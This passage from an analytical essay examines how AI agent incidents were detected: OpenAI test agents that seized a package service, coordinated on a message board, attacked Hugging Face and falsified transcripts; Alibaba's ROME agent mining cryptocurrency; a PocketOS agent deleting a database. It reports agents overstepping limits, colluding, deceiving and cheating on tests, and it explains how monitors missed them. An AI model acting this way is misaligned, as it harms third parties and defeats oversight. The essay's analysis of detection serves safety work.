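By then the agents had held administrator rights over the package service for at least several hours, and kept them for another eight days. Their traffic overloaded the service, which crashed late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other changes showing that the agents controlled the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuild.

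The crash was a lucky signal, since agents that sent less traffic might not have caused one. The responders then treated the break-in as a software flaw. They repaired it and reported it to the vendor, but OpenAI went on testing models that were inclined to look for others. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point about the message board or the significance of the agents' messages. Its responders had discovered the board's existence, the most important fact about the incident, eight days earlier.

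### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July the agents started a new message board. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them had used it by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI detected none of this at the time. The messages were a good record of what the agents were doing, but nobody was reading them. OpenAI later gave METR a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries.

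No one received a tip about the attack, though tips are the most common way human fraud is discovered. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, quotes three agents that considered warning a human and reports that METR found none that tried. METR could have missed an attempt, because it read most of the transcripts with AI tools that it calls often unreliable, but a warning that reached a person would presumably have come to light anyway. A human plot with 700 members would probably have leaked. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

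Hugging Face noticed the agents' unsanctioned activity. The agents first extracted confidential data from its servers early on Saturday 11 July. Once they could run commands there, they gained administrator access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to an AI system that sorts security data and connects related signals. But the system's warning did not reach the staff on call, and the resulting two-day delay was long given that the intruder needed only half a day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also all came on a Saturday or Sunday, though this may be a coincidence.

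Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what had happened. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

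Hugging Face now understood the attack but not who was behind it. When it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it suggested that the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model without any. It had observed that the agents' software looked like a security research tool, but it did not suggest that they might have escaped from a developer's own test.

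OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had cleaned up after agents that took over one of its servers during a hacking test. It now knew that autonomous agents had broken into another company, but it had not yet connected the two incidents. The staff who ask suppliers about data breaches may have known little about the test servers. A search of OpenAI's network records for signs of contact with Hugging Face that weekend might have answered the question three days sooner.

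### The credentials that linked the two cases

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, about 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based, when its security tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. The alert worked, but the response was too slow to stop agents from reading 956 stored secrets in the meantime, including credentials for the security tool.

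The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken longer to discover its part in the break-in.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, they learned that the company had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the replaced credentials his favourite detail.

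This was also when an ordinary comparison of records finally worked. Each company had compiled its evidence without knowing about the other's, and the same credentials appeared in both sets. A receiving note exposes a false invoice in the same way. Neither company had been able to identify the incident from its own records alone, and they compared records only because OpenAI asked for help with something else.

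OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, nine days after the first intrusion at Hugging Face and about eight weeks after the sighting in May. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models most involved, but on 29 July they found one more version still running with little traffic.

### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI replies that its commercial products have protections these tests lacked. After the incident, it gave some of the recorded runs to its auto-review system, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier steps before they take effect. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. With the instructions and software OpenAI uses in production, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. OpenAI also says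 the software it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI made these judgements in hindsight, knowing which runs contained the misconduct and what kind to look for. It gives no false-alarm rate for the reviewer or the monitor. That figure is essential because, when misconduct is rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even if the rate is low. OpenAI also says that its production safeguards would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but much of that work was authorised hacking, so flagging all of it would not show which break-ins were unauthorised.

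People would also have needed to respond to an alarm better than they did on 27 June, when they investigated and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now requires responders to pause anything they cannot clear within half an hour, which addresses that failure more directly than another monitor would. It is also defining which behaviour requires escalation and who may stop a test. A fairer trial of the whole system would be to plant misconduct in new evaluations without telling the responders, then measure how long they take to pause the affected evaluation.

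OpenAI had disabled some safeguards on purpose, so the incident is weak evidence about how often a customer's agent would behave this way. But a company can test a powerful agent internally long before releasing it in a product, and the company's own systems are exposed from the first day of testing.

### Alerts that looked like an intruder

A team at Alibaba at first failed to recognize its own agent as the source of security violations. The team was training ROME, a model designed to carry out long software tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an urgent early-morning meeting after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations.

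The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The strange traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that it had started the actions itself. None of its tasks included instructions to mine cryptocurrency or required it to do so.

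The training team understood what the agent had done, but the first signal came from a firewall outside the training process, not from measurements of the model's learning. Mining also took computing power away from training and raised costs, so a check on computer use might have found it eventually. At the paperclip plant, the design office's separate electricity meter would serve the same purpose.

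The agent's repeated mining helped the team find the cause. If it had mined only once, they might have blamed an intruder who got away. The discovery also depended on someone thinking to compare security records with training records, and on the clocks behind both sets of records agreeing. *Let It Flow* does not give the time between the first alert and the correct explanation, and the account is the team's own. Still, the team had little reason to invent a story in which its model misused its employer's computers.

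### Two hours at Meta and nine seconds at PocketOS

According to Basckeira, in *An AI Agent Caused a Data Breach at Meta*, an AI agent at Meta answered an employee's question on an internal forum in March 2026 without being asked to. An engineer followed the agent's advice and unintentionally widened access to an internal system. The improper access lasted about two hours.

Two hours is short compared with the eight weeks at OpenAI, but that is how long the access stayed open, not how long it took anyone to realise that an agent was involved. A log of permission changes would correctly name the engineer, so an investigator would learn of the agent's role only by asking why the engineer made the change or by finding the forum post. A count of unsanctioned actions based only on the agent's own permissions would miss the case.

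The plant would have the same difficulty if its agent advised a machine operator to use a different wire setting. The agent might have no access to the machine, and the log would show the operator's name. A useful audit trail would therefore let the operator record where the instruction came from.

In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS deleted the production database, the live data the company's service depended on, in nine seconds. Such a loss is hard to overlook, because software that needs the data stops working properly. The problem was the speed of the deletion, since noticing the loss afterward does not bring the data back.

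OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing an alert is 200 times as long as the deletion took. A person watching the screen could hardly have understood the command and intervened in time. Harm usually grows with the speed of the action and the delay in detecting it, but here all of it was done before any realistic check could finish. Protection against such a deletion has to be in place beforehand, as a restriction on what the agent may delete or a backup it cannot reach.

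### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

In 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its ordinary trading software, which did not use modern AI, sent faulty orders for 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) shows how a firm can have a warning, and even people watching a screen, yet still not understand what its own software is doing.

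A technician had copied new code to seven of the firm's eight order servers and missed the last one. The 97 automated emails about the error began at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, which gave the firm 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened. But the firm had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Staff also did not use them to diagnose the problem once trading had started.

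After the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the firm from exceeding it. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure telling its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to find the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which caused those servers to send wrong orders as well.

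According to the SEC, Knight could have prevented the disaster by having someone double-check the installation or by monitoring the emails routinely. This judgment benefits from hindsight, as do OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. The SEC does not say how many similar emails staff received on an ordinary day. If they received hundreds, 97 more would have been easy to ignore. The lack of a double-check is harder to excuse, because checking would have taken little effort and did not depend on anyone spotting an unusual message.

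Knight had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July 2026 was similarly narrow. It closed the route the agents had used but left them free to search for another.

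### What a catalogue of incidents leaves out

Well-known cases are a poor sample of what AI agents do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives a broader view. Before the Hugging Face attack, it listed 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 of these in its own tests of models' abilities. It took 21 from the reports that Anthropic publishes with new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the other two anonymously.

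In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent exceeded its authority and used some deception. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. But METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if somebody had applied it.

The conclusion may be correct, but the list would almost certainly have supported it either way. An incident is listed only if someone discovers and reports it, and people often discover these incidents by reading an agent's records, so an agent that had successfully erased its records would be much less likely to appear. METR itself says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

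Suppose AI agents cause 100 incidents, 50 open and 50 well concealed. If people discover 90 per cent of the open incidents and 10 per cent of the concealed ones, they will find 45 open incidents and 5 concealed ones. Concealment would seem to occur in a tenth of incidents when it really occurs in half, and describing the 50 known cases more carefully would not correct the error.

The sources also affect which incidents are on the list. Almost half come from Anthropic's documents, which may reflect how much the company publishes more than how its models behave. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, then chose its 18 incidents as the most interesting from a quick review of such cases. The list is good evidence that particular kinds of misconduct happen, but it cannot show how common they are or which company's agents are worst.

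Dyck and colleagues could estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden because Arthur Andersen's collapse brought sudden scrutiny to its former clients. The Hugging Face incident prompted slightly similar scrutiny inside OpenAI, which went back through millions of recorded runs with better methods of searching for misconduct. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during the training of several models, and that some forms of cheating had become more common as training went on. It also dated the first file that agents had left in the package service to 20 April, more than a month before the team's sighting. OpenAI's earlier checks had clearly missed some misconduct, but the company does not give the totals needed to calculate what share they had caught.

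The falsified transcripts from the July incident also weaken the catalogue's finding about erased evidence, though METR found that the agents' preparations were still visible in the records. METR adds that its search might have missed larger or more sophisticated falsifications.

### Who noticed, and how late

The length of a detection delay depends on whose knowledge counts. An internal team at OpenAI saw the forbidden internet access at about the time it began. The delay was close to zero if that team was responsible for the agents, but at least a month if only the people who could stop the tests count.

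Security equipment gave the first useful signal in several of these cases, whereas tips were the main source of detection in ACFE's fraud study. This difference reflects the firms' monitoring as much as the agents' behavior. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba all had software that monitored their networks, and much of what their agents did passed through those networks. An order for too much wire would look like normal traffic to a firewall, so the storekeeper would still be more likely to notice it.

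At first, Alibaba's team suspected an intruder, and Hugging Face thought of an attacker using a commercial or open-weight model. Both reasonably began with causes they already knew. A firm that uses agents can shorten this stage of an investigation by checking what its own agents were doing at the time of any unexplained incident, which takes little effort if the logs' timestamps are synchronized.

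| Case | First signal | Who understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Automated emails to staff before trading | Technology staff, after trading had begun | 89 minutes of unread warnings, then about 45 minutes of wrong orders |
| ROME, reported in 2025 | Firewall alerts | The training team, by comparing timestamps | Not given |
| Meta, March 2026 | Not given | Not given | About two hours of improper access |
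| PocketOS, April 2026 | Not given | Not given | The deletion took nine seconds |
| OpenAI's agents on the internet, from May 2026 | An internal team's observation | Incident responders, in July | More than a month from the sighting to an effective response |
| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by Hugging Face | AI-assisted security monitoring | Its own staff, who did not know whose agents they were | About two days until it cut off access |
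| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | A security alert about a separate attack on OpenAI | Both companies, by comparing credentials | Nine days |
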